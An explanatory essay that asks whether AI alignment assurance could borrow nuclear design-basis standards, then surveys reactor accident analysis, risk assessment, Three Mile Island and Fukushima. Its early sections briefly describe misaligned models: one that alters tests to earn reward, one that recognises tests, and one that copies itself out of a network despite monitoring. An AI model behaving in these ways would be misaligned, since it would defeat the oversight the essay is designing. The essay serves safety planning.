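# Design-Basis Threats and Credible-Accident Standards for AI Alignment Assurance

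## What is a design basis, and what would one be for in AI alignment?

A design basis is the written set of events and conditions that a system's builders must show it can withstand. Nuclear engineers use the term for reactors. Security planners at nuclear sites use a related term, the design basis threat, for the attackers a facility must be able to defeat. Aircraft designers classify failures by how severe their effects are and how rare they must be. All three aim to prepare a system for more than ordinary conditions, but not for everything imaginable. Some specialists in critical systems now suggest that AI developers consider the idea.

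A water-cooled power reactor shows how a design basis works. Pressurized water carries heat away from the fuel. If a pipe breaks, the water escapes and the fuel heats up, even after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the core keeps giving off heat. US regulations therefore require an emergency cooling system. The eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* covers pipe breaks of every size, up to the complete severing of the largest coolant pipe, with water pouring from both ends. It does not cover a gross rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core, though such a rupture is conceivable.

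Engineers call such a break a postulated event, meaning that they assume for the sake of analysis that it happens, whether or not it ever has. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines the term as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the equipment that protects public health and safety.

An acceptance criterion defines what it means to "withstand" an event by setting a limit that the system must not exceed during it. For the broken pipe, there are five criteria. The cladding, which is the metal tubing around the fuel, must stay at or below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Oxidation may consume no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The hydrogen produced when hot metal reacts with water may not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The last two criteria are not numerical.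 The core must keep a shape that water can still cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

Margin is the distance between what the analysis predicts and the limit. If a calculation gave a peak of 1,900 °F, the margin would be 300 °F. Engineers also add margin to the event they design for, to allow for what they do not know. The NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (reprinted by CustomsMobile) require designers to start from the most severe earthquakes, floods and storms on record near the site, then add enough margin to cover the limited accuracy, quantity and time span of those records.

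US law also uses the term in a narrower sense. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, reproduces the legal definition, under which "design bases" are each component's functions and the values that engineers choose as reference bounds for its design. The two senses are connected because the postulated accident often determines those values. For example, the size of a pipe break determines the flow a pump must supply to compensate for it.

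Somebody then has to persuade a regulator or a company's board that the system meets its criteria. Many industries use a document called a safety case for this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, based on evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptably low for a particular use. A safety case has objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. A file of passed tests is not enough, because the argument has to reach a conclusion about outcomes, and its readers start by assuming the system is unsafe. A design basis would supply much of the objectives and scope. Critics think safety cases create false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

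### Three standards of assurance

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough. A builder can seek that confidence for the worst conceivable case, the average case, or a bounded set of credible cases. The choice largely determines how much work the builder must do and what they can prove.

The worst-case standard requires a machine to be safe whatever happens, and for most machines no design can meet it. However many pumps and barriers a reactor has, an objector can always add one more simultaneous failure, so the only sure way to comply is not to build the reactor. A design can meet the standard where a physical limit rules out the accident, but arguments that strong are scarce. For example, a civil reactor's core is designed to hold too little fissile material to explode like a bomb. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls this argument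 much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely.

An average-case standard takes far less work to apply. The builder samples ordinary use, counts the failures and weighs the harm. This method suits common faults, which matter for AI because, as Bloomfield and Rushby warn, minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. But it misses rare disasters. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of not appearing in ten thousand test tasks, yet it would appear about ten times a day in a product that handles ten million tasks daily. If the fault doesn't appear in the sample, the average-case figures are the same whether it misspells a name or causes a catastrophe.

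The design-basis approach falls between these two. It needs a list of credible events, a criterion for each, and a plan for events not on the list. The list can be short because one severe event can stand for many milder ones. A sea wall that holds against the largest wave on the list should also hold against smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers either pick justified worst-case events that bound the space of possibilities, such as the largest credible tsunami, or work with a distribution of events.

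This standard also has drawbacks. Somebody must decide what counts as credible, and the public carries the risk of everything beyond that line. Mistakes are also most likely to occur in drawing up the list of credible accidents. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, investigators have traced failures in modern aircraft to the step of checking that the safety requirements cover all the hazards. No accident has come from a failure in the later step of verifying that the system matched its specification. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the hazard analysis had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of one faulty sensor. If the list omits a hazard, people remain exposed to it even when developers handle every listed hazard flawlessly, and more testing against the same list does not protect them.

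### Learned systems and misalignment

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, and a reviewer can compare them with a specification. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead. A large language model, the kind of system behind current AI assistants, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the function on examples, scores the output, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. The developer chooses the data and the scoring, but nobody writes the rules the finished model follows, and researchers understand only fragments of how the numbers produce its behaviour.

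Bloomfield and Rushby observe that confidence in critical software rests on a strong understanding of how it works, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Developers instead test the system from the outside, for instance with random inputs or by having people try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). Bloomfield and Rushby write that such methods deliver "very low confidence". They propose surrounding the learned component with simpler parts whose behaviour engineers can establish to a higher standard, such as a monitor that checks the component's output.

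An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. For example, if a developer rewards a model for producing code that passes a set of tests, training might yield a model that writes good code or one that alters the tests, since either behaviour earns the reward. Misalignment differs from error, as when a model gets a sum wrong, and from misuse, where a person uses an obedient model to cause harm. Misalignment is most worrying in capable systems that can act on their own over many steps, because they could work around the people and monitors meant to correct them.

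No one can yet read a model's aims reliably from its numbers, so anyone who designs safeguards has to assume something about them, and researchers disagree about what. Some would assume a hostile model, one that tries to defeat the safeguards. Safeguards designed this way do not depend on any claim about what training produced, or on good behaviour in tests, which proves little if a model can recognise a test. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case of this sort around an "inability argument": the system might attempt serious harm but is not capable enough to succeed. This resembles the fissile-material argument and has some of its strength, but the capabilities of AI models rise from one generation to the next, whereas the amount of fuel in a core stays within its design. For systems with much more dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues suggest two other arguments, both less straightforward: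 that the developer's safeguards work, or that the system, though able to cause a catastrophe, will not do so.

Others would plan for the typical model. Restrictions designed for a determined saboteur slow down useful work, and they address the wrong problem if most trained models merely make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby raise a parallel objection to the safety commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, although they are criticizing a focus on hostile users rather than hostile models. They complain that the commitments single out catastrophic applications and hostile environments without explaining how these were chosen. They want companies to study representative risks too, in enough detail to find out whether the assurance methods work.

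Part of this disagreement goes away when planners consider a model's aims and abilities separately. They can assume the worst about its aims while assuming limits on its abilities. They have to assume some limits, because a hostile model of unlimited ability would by definition defeat every safeguard. Security planners already treat human attackers this way. The remaining disagreement is about how much ability to assume, and whether the model's hostility is credible enough to justify planning for it.

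### What a bounded standard would offer

The most immediate benefit of a design basis would be a requirement that someone can test. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. A design basis could instead require that the safeguards stop a model with a stated set of tools and stated knowledge of the monitoring from copying itself out of the company's network. Testers can instruct a model to make the attempt and count how often it succeeds. Others can then examine and dispute the result, which may mislead if the instructed model is a poor stand-in for a misaligned one.

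A design basis also contains a stopping rule. Once the reactor's owner has shown with high probability that the worst of the listed breaks stays within the five criteria, that obligation is met. Anyone who wants further protection must then propose changing the list or the limits, which people can debate openly. The nuclear rule also sets out when work must start again. If a change to the calculation, or an error in it, moves the predicted peak temperature by more than 50 °F, the owner has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other corrective action. Buhl and colleagues include a similar trigger in their illustrative safety case. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software and for a set amount of further training. Beyond those buffers, the developer must prepare a new case. AI models change so often that a stopping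 rule would be of little use without such a trigger.

Then there is the remainder. A design basis obliges its authors to say what they have left out, and the nuclear field has a name for it. The NRC, in *Beyond design-basis accidents*, applies the term to accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Regulators analyse them all the same, to learn what a design can take. Draft guidance that accompanies a rule the NRC proposed in 2026 would attach numbers to the boundary, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explains in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026):

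| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | Status in the draft guidance | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design basis event | Conservative analysis |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond design basis event | Realistic analysis, with a check on remaining margins |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Not credible | No evaluation, unless another regulation requires it |

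The terms look less tidy than the figures. The committee, which advises the NRC, pointed out that the older term "design basis accident" would still have no definition in the main body of reactor licensing rules. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the region beyond the design basis into known threats that planners set aside, often as incredible, and true unknowns. A document that states what lies outside the design basis can list only what somebody has thought of, so protection against the unknowns has to come from a general capacity to recover. Building in that capacity may make a system more expensive and less well suited to the events that are on the list.

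Bloomfield and Rushby refer explicitly to the nuclear design basis in discussing AI. They describe it as the worst-case environmental challenges that a system must address, place it within hazard analysis, and list "Design Basis Events and Threats" among the topics that AI safety frameworks should cover. They do not draft a design basis for AI, and they caution that events can vary along many dimensions, so it may be difficult to enumerate a set with adequate coverage. Their definition also concerns challenges from the environment, whereas a misaligned model would be part of the system that the design basis is supposed to protect.

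A design basis for misaligned AI faces three difficulties. First, extreme risks can require failure rates as low as one in a billion hours of operation, and outside testing of a learned component provides far less assurance than that. Second, there is no long record of the most serious AI failures from which to estimate their frequency, so developers must find other grounds for judging whether one is credible. Third, the developer's own training produces the adversary, so its abilities and aims may change with every new model.

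## How do nuclear regulators choose the accidents a reactor must withstand?

When the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, began licensing power reactors in the 1950s, it too lacked an accident record, because no large power reactor had run long enough for anyone to know how it would fail. AEC reviewers therefore considered the worst accident an informed engineer could find credible, which they called the maximum credible accident. The applicant had to show that people living nearby would be safe if it happened.

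For a water-cooled reactor, the accident chosen was usually a break in the largest coolant pipe. Reviewers assumed that the fuel then melted and released much of its radioactivity into the containment, the strong, nearly airtight building around the reactor. Under the assumptions in a technical document accompanying the AEC's 1962 siting rules, all the radioactive gases such as xenon, half the iodine and 1% of the solid material escaped from the core, while the containment held and leaked only slowly. A site was acceptable if a person standing at its boundary for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, with a separate limit for the thyroid.

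In 1957, while Congress was considering how to insure nuclear plants, the AEC had Brookhaven National Laboratory estimate the damage a major accident could do. The laboratory's report, WASH-740, put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. It assumed that half the core's radioactive material reached the open air as microscopic particles, that no containment stopped it, and that the weather was as bad as possible. WASH-740 did not explain how half a core could turn into fine dust, and it relied on fallout data from bomb tests to estimate how the cloud would spread.

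WASH-740 also estimated the probability of such an accident at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). At 3,400 deaths per accident, that averages out to anywhere from one death every 30 reactor-years to one every 300,000. No regulator could base a decision on a range that wide. When Brookhaven revised the study in 1964–65 for the larger reactors then on order, the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, and the AEC did not publish the revision until 1973.

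The two accidents differ mainly in whether the containment holds. The AEC treated containment failure as not credible, which was reasonable for small reactors. By the mid-1960s, however, utilities were ordering plants several times larger, and engineers realised that a molten core of that size might break through the containment, so the last barrier was no longer independent of the accident it was meant to contain. The AEC turned to preventing the core from melting, which meant proving that the emergency cooling would work. After long public hearings, it issued the cooling rule in January 1974.

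Over the same years, a set of design-basis accidents replaced the single maximum accident. Each accident tests a different function. For example, a pipe break tests cooling, and a control rod suddenly thrown out of the core tests whether the plant can survive a burst of power.

### Why the list rested on judgement

The early reviewers had too little operating experience to rank these accidents by frequency. If an event happens at random at an average rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. So after N reactor-years without the event, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 3/N. After 50 reactor-years without a large pipe break, they could rule out only frequencies above about 0.06 per reactor-year, a limit too high to be reassuring.

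Operating experience alone is too limited to show that a large pipe break is rare enough to fall outside the design basis. The US industry had accumulated almost 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), and no commercial power reactor has suffered a complete break of its largest coolant pipe. But the statistical upper bound on the frequency of such a break is still 3/4,000, or about 7.5 in 10,000 per year, well above the 1-in-10,000 line that the NRC's draft guidance would draw around the design basis. To justify a lower estimate, analysts have to add other evidence, such as records of cracks and small leaks, calculations of how metal fractures, and expert opinion.

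The early engineers relied instead on their knowledge of mechanisms. They could describe how a pipe might crack and part, so they put pipe breaks on the list. They left out a gross rupture of the reactor vessel because they trusted its thick steel, the manufacturing codes and the inspections. Oddly, this reasoning can lead engineers to judge an event credible for one purpose and not for another. A pipe that breaks under pressure whips about and can smash nearby equipment. Under Criterion 4 of the General Design Criteria, reproduced by What is Nuclear, designers may leave such dynamic effects out of the design basis if an approved analysis shows that the rupture is extremely unlikely. The emergency cooling must still cope with the same break.

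### A large loss-of-coolant accident, step by step

The analysis starts with the break. The eCFR text requires the analyst to consider enough different sizes and locations to make sure that the calculations include the most severe case, which is not always the largest break. In the 2007 safety analysis for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the break that came closest to the oxidation limit was a double-ended rupture at a pump's outlet, with the flow scaled to 0.8 of the full rate.

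The analyst next applies the single-failure criterion, which requires the plant to perform its safety function even if any one component fails when needed. Everything that fails as a direct result counts as part of the same failure. The analyst also assumes that the plant has lost power from the grid, so its pumps depend on diesel generators. The failure chosen is therefore often a diesel generator that does not start, which disables every pump it powers. To pass, a plant needs at least two separate sets of emergency equipment, called trains, each able to do the job alone.

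The criterion is simple to apply and gives designers a clear reason to install duplicates, but it doesn't account for how likely each failure is. A valve that sticks once in a hundred attempts counts the same as one that sticks once in a hundred thousand. The criterion also doesn't require the analyst to consider two unrelated failures together, even where both are fairly common.

A modern large reactor produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat. The loss of water stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay still supplies more than 200 megawatts in the first seconds and roughly 50 megawatts after an hour. To calculate what happens next, the analyst can use a set of prescribed assumptions, known as Appendix K, that push the result upwards. They assume that the reactor is running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe breaks, that decay heat is 20% higher than the 1971 industry standard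 gives, and that the hot cladding reacts with steam at the rate given by an equation Baker and Just published in 1962. Since 1988 the owner has been allowed to use a realistic model instead, with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty. The analysis must then show a high probability, which NRC guidance interprets as 95%, that the reactor would stay within the limits.

With the inputs fixed, a computer program follows the accident through time:

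1. Water and steam rush out of both ends of the pipe. Pressure in the reactor collapses from about 150 times atmospheric pressure within half a minute, and the core is left mostly dry.
2. Tanks of water held under gas pressure empty into the system as soon as its pressure drops below theirs. They need no electricity. Some of this water escapes through the break.
3. The surviving diesel generator starts, and its pumps take over from the tanks.
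4. Water refills the bottom of the vessel and then rises through the core. The cladding keeps heating until the water and the steam it produces carry heat away faster than decay supplies it. Within minutes the temperature peaks and falls.
5. When the storage tank runs low, the pumps switch to the water that has collected on the containment floor and recirculate it for as long as the core needs cooling.

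The analyst compares the results with the five acceptance criteria. The limits on temperature (2,200 °F) and oxidation (17%) exist mainly because oxidised cladding turns brittle and could shatter when cold water reaches it. The oxidation figure covers all the oxygen the metal has absorbed, including through its inner surface if the cladding bursts. At Palo Verde the calculated peak was 2,110 °F, which is 90 °F below the limit, in addition to any margin from the pessimistic inputs.

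That margin is only as reliable as the limit it is measured against. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC proposed new criteria because research had found causes of brittle cladding that the old ones did not cover, including hydrogen that the metal absorbs in normal use. NRC staff sent the commissioners a final version two years later (McCree, 2016, *Draft Final Rule*), but the 1974 limits were still in force in July 2026.

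Critics have wanted to change the limits for other reasons. The petitioner Mark Leyse argued in 2009 that the 2,200 °F limit was too lenient, according to the NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*. Another petition, described in the Federal Register, asked the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that may burst, set at 1% for a small break and 10% for a large one. The list of breaks could also change, since draft NRC staff guidance would allow some break locations to count as beyond design basis, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

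### From the worst accident to the likely one

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority attacked the idea behind the maximum credible accident, arguing that accidents range from frequent to rare with no natural line between credible and incredible. A reactor that survived its maximum credible accident might still be dangerous if many lesser accidents were likely. He proposed plotting every accident on a chart, with the amount of radioactive iodine released on one axis and frequency on the other. A sloping line, now called the Farmer curve, separated acceptable from unacceptable combinations. On logarithmic scales he gave most of the line a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. This is stricter than keeping frequency multiplied by release constant, which would require the larger release to be only ten times rarer.

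To use such a chart, analysts must calculate the frequencies of accidents that have never happened. Probabilistic risk assessment does this by breaking an accident into smaller events for which data exist. It uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a pipe break, and branches on whether each safety function works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one function to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

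A simplified example shows how they fit together. Suppose a small pipe break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years and requires emergency injection, which has two pump trains. Each train independently fails once in 100 demands, so both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Suppose also that common-cause failures, such as a maintenance error repeated on both pumps, disable both trains with probability 0.0009. The fault tree adds the two probabilities, so injection fails with probability 0.001, and nine in ten of those failures have a shared cause. A third identical pump would barely reduce that probability if the same error could disable it too.

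If injection works, the plant later has to switch to recirculating water from the containment floor. Suppose this fails four times in 1,000. The event tree then has three outcomes:

| Injection | Recirculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (0.999) | Works (0.996) | 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.996 ≈ 1 in 1,000 | Core stays cool |
| Works (0.999) | Fails (0.004) | 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.004 ≈ 4 in a million | Core damage |
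| Fails (0.001) | Makes no difference | 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million | Core damage |

The two bad outcomes add up to 5 in a million. The analyst repeats this calculation for every initiating event and sums the results to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which the fuel is seriously damaged. A large break is ten times rarer, so with the same failure probabilities it contributes 0.5 in a million. A transient, an upset with no broken pipe, can contribute more. If the plant loses its normal supply of water to the steam generators once a year, the backup supply fails once in 10,000 demands, and the operators fail to find another way to cool the core one time in ten, the transient contributes 10 in a million. The total for the three events is 15.5 in a million, of which the large break accounts for about 3%.

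The Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, found the same pattern in real plants. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed two US reactors and published its results in 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Small breaks and transients contributed more to that risk than the large break, which had been the subject of years of AEC hearings. The large break is more violent, but it is rare, and the plant has equipment built for it. Small upsets happen much more often and give equipment and operators more chances to fail in combinations that the single-failure criterion ignores.

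WASH-1400's risk estimates were less reliable than its ranking of accidents. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC that the method was sound but that the study had understated its uncertainties. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a transient and a small leak through a stuck-open valve.

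Like the design basis, event trees leave out any accident nobody thought of, so the calculated total doesn't include it. They do, however, let analysts rank the accidents on the list and find out which safeguards matter most.

### Sorting events by frequency

Risk studies and operating experience led the NRC to add requirements for accidents outside the original design basis, such as the loss of all alternating-current power at a site or a transient in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down. The NRC explains in its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that it first considered putting such events in the design-basis category. It decided against this because experience had shown that plants could handle them without the full set of conservative assumptions and specially qualified equipment.

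The industry-led Licensing Modernization Project, whose method the NRC endorsed in 2020, sorts accidents by the frequency of the whole sequence, from the initiating event to the final outcome. Planned activities such as start-up and refuelling are normal operation and fall outside the bands. The sequences from the example above would be sorted as follows:

| Frequency of the sequence, per plant-year | Category | Example |
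|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or more | Anticipated operational occurrence | Normal feedwater lost, backup works |
| From 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 100 | Design basis event | Small break, all cooling works |
| From 1 in 2 million up to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond design basis event | Small break, recirculation fails |
| Below 1 in 2 million | Below the lowest band | Large break, injection fails |

The NRC's draft guidance, with cut-offs at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, classifies events by the frequency of the initiating event alone. The small break is therefore a design basis event however the plant responds. The traditional analysis then assumes one additional failure, so it would not examine the loss of both injection trains. The NRC says it chose this measure because calculating the frequency of whole sequences generally takes a full risk assessment, which the existing licensing rules do not require.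 The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that two methods with the same vocabulary but different measures and cut-offs could cause confusion.

The draft guidance compares the threshold with the upper 95% confidence bound on an event's frequency, rather than with the best estimate. A pipe break therefore stays in the design basis if analysts think it happens once in 20,000 reactor-years but cannot exclude once in 5,000. For events beyond the design basis, analysts may count on ordinary equipment that the accident has not damaged, but they must look for cliff edges, where a slightly worse event would have far worse consequences.

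*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites British limits under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Similar numbers in other rules can describe a different event, such as a broken pipe. The paper also describes US nuclear regulation as an unusual case in which regulators use risk thresholds mostly indirectly, to help decide which safety measures to require. It recommends that AI developers likewise use thresholds to help decide which model capabilities call for extra safeguards, but not rely on them alone, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

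### The 2026 rules

The rules described so far were developed around water-cooled reactors. Some new designs have no metal cladding, so a 2,200 °F cladding limit could not apply to them. On 30 March 2026 the NRC published a final rule for such plants, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). It took effect on 29 April as Part 53 of the nuclear regulations, an alternative to the existing licensing routes.

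Part 53 combines the two traditions. Under the eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, an applicant must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic evaluation of risk, use it to help select the accidents, and update it at least every five years. The applicant must still analyse each design-basis accident deterministically, which means assuming that the accident happens, regardless of its probability. The analysis must be conservative, and the only plant equipment it may rely on is equipment classed as safety-related. CustomsMobile's *Safety criteria for design-basis accidents* gives the acceptance criterion as a dose of no more than 25 rem to a person at the site boundary in any two-hour period. The AEC used the same number in 1962, although the method of calculating the dose has since changed.

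For less likely accidents, Part 53 is much less specific. The applicant proposes risk measures and targets, which must be acceptable to the NRC, but the rule gives no numbers for either, according to the eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*. The rule also requires defence in depth, which the copy of the definitions at Lexaris describes as two or more independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single layer, however strong. The layers are meant to compensate for uncertainty, including errors in the risk assessment.

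The July 2026 proposal would bring more of this approach into the older rules, which still govern existing plants. It would define design basis events and beyond design basis events. It would also drop the requirement that every applicant analyse an ejected or dropped control rod, and let applicants propose a different accident to test control of the chain reaction. Owners could use risk figures to show that a change to a plant is small enough to make without prior approval. According to the advisory committee, such a change could add at most 5 in 10 million to the yearly core damage frequency, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. In the NRC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, says the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

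As of early October 2026, none of this was law. Public comments were due by 31 August, and Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the final rule was expected in December. The new definitions would apply to applications submitted 180 days or more after the rule takes effect. Existing plants could choose to adopt them, and those that did could exclude some events from their analysis as not credible.

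The advisory committee broadly supports the proposal but doubts that frequency alone is enough. It suggests adding limits on consequences within each band, much as Farmer's chart did. It also objects to the draft guidance's statement that any plant that complies with the existing rules has adequate defence in depth. The committee accepts this for large water-cooled reactors, because the NRC built those rules from their operating history. New designs have different coolants and safety systems and little operating history, so the committee wants their designers to assess defence in depth separately.

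## What happens when an accident exceeds the design basis?

A design basis rests on assumptions about which events can happen, how severe they can be, and whether one safeguard still works when another fails. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island followed a sequence of events that the plant's design basis did not include. The design basis for Fukushima Daiichi did include a tsunami, but the one that struck in 2011 was far larger than the designers had assumed, and it disabled safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

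### Three Mile Island

The accident in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with an ordinary malfunction. According to the NRC's *Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, so a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates that pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant through an opening much smaller than a severed main pipe would leave.

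The operators did not know that the valve was stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which stayed high while the core was running short of water. Emergency injection had started automatically at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely and worried that it would, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

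The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency water injection running. They did not, and the valve leaked coolant for more than two hours. About half the core melted, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

Planners wrongly assumed that their list of accidents was complete. It included small leaks, since the rules covered breaks of every size, but it left out the case where operators misread a small leak and turned down the equipment meant to deal with it. The commission blamed a "preoccupation" with large breaks. These develop so fast that designers have to automate the response, whereas a small leak leaves time for people to intervene, rightly or wrongly. Roger Mattson, an NRC director, testified that planners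 had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so leaving him out of the analysis seemed cautious.

Three Mile Island is therefore an exception to the idea that one severe event can stand for many milder ones. This works for a sea wall because large and small waves differ mainly in height. Large and small leaks differ in size, but also in how fast they develop, what the instruments show, and how much the outcome depends on people.

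The hydrogen from the damaged core was also unexpected. During licensing, the plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly in the containment until weeks after a large break. In the first ten hours after this small break, enough collected to burn and raise the building's pressure by 28 pounds per square inch. The acceptance criterion allowed no more hydrogen than would come from oxidising 1% of the cladding. The President's Commission estimated that 44% to 63% of the zirconium, the metal the cladding is made of, had oxidised.

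Several engineers had warned of such an accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also interfered with the injection. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the staff closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, wrote more than a year before Three Mile Island that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Neither his company nor the NRC gave the operators clear instructions. The commission also noted that, on WASH-1400's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like this within the roughly 400 reactor-years it had accumulated.

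Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, was more reassuring. He argued in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that the accident gave no grounds for new fears about reactors, because engineers had already analysed and predicted this type of accident. They had, but that knowledge had not changed the operators' training. The design basis had even become an argument against preparing. As early as 1975, the NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents. According to the President's Commission, an industry association objected, partly because the instruments would cover accidents beyond the design basis.

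### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's east coast. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the connection to the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. Up to this point, the plant had responded as designed.

The tsunami arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards, gives the heights. The plant's original design assumed a maximum of 3.1 metres, the height observed at a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. Seawalls designed for 5.5 metres held back the first wave, which reached 4 to 5 metres. The second wave came about ten minutes later and reached 14 to 15 metres, more than four times the original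 assumption.

The assumed size was too small because the designers relied on a short historical record. That record contained no large earthquake on the stretch of seabed facing the plant, and the designers took this as support for the low figure. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake there credible, although earthquakes that large had struck Chile and Alaska in the 1960s in similar geological settings.

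The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised its tsunami estimate to 6.1 metres in 2009 and lifted some pump motors. Trial calculations between 2007 and 2009, which assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake directly offshore, gave a tsunami height of around 15 metres. TEPCO asked Japan's civil engineering society to review the method, and that review was still under way in March 2011. In the meantime TEPCO added no protection against a wave of that size, and the regulator did not order any.

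The flood also disproved the assumption that safeguards would fail independently. Of the site's 13 emergency diesel generators, only one, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. If each had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would be about 10⁻²³. Most of the generators depended on seawater for cooling, and the wave wrecked the seawater pumps. Three, including the one that kept running, were air-cooled as a precaution against that kind of shared weakness. The other two air-cooled generators appear to have escaped the water, but it ruined their electrical switchgear in a basement.

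The water also reached the batteries or their connections at Units 1, 2 and 4, so operators could no longer read pressures and water levels. In 1991, a leaking pipe at Unit 1 had already let water into the room that housed its emergency power system, but TEPCO still left flooding out of its probabilistic assessments.

Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth to contain failures like these. The IAEA's version has five levels:

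1. Sound design and careful operation prevent departures from normal running.
2. Monitoring and control systems catch departures before they become accidents.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, control the accidents in the design basis.
4. Accident management limits the damage from worse accidents, above all by protecting the containment.
5. Emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from any radioactive release.

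The flood disabled equipment at the first three levels at once, cut off the power and disabled the instruments that the fourth level needed. Workers prepared fire pumps to inject water, but these worked only at low pressure, and the valves for lowering the reactor pressure needed electricity and compressed air. TEPCO's accident guidelines had assumed that alternating-current power would return promptly and that the batteries would always work. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted and their containments failed. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people.

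The IAEA describes TEPCO's approach to accident management as typical of international practice at the time. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, similarly concluded that both TEPCO and the wider commercial nuclear industry had been unprepared for such extreme conditions (INPO, 2012).

### Planning for the design basis to fail

After Fukushima, the IAEA kept defence in depth but asked designers to do more at its fourth level. Its main design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), covers design extension conditions, which the IAEA introduced in 2012. These are selected accidents worse than the design-basis accidents, and designers must still provide equipment for them and keep releases within acceptable limits. Some involve extra failures without serious fuel damage, and others a melted core.

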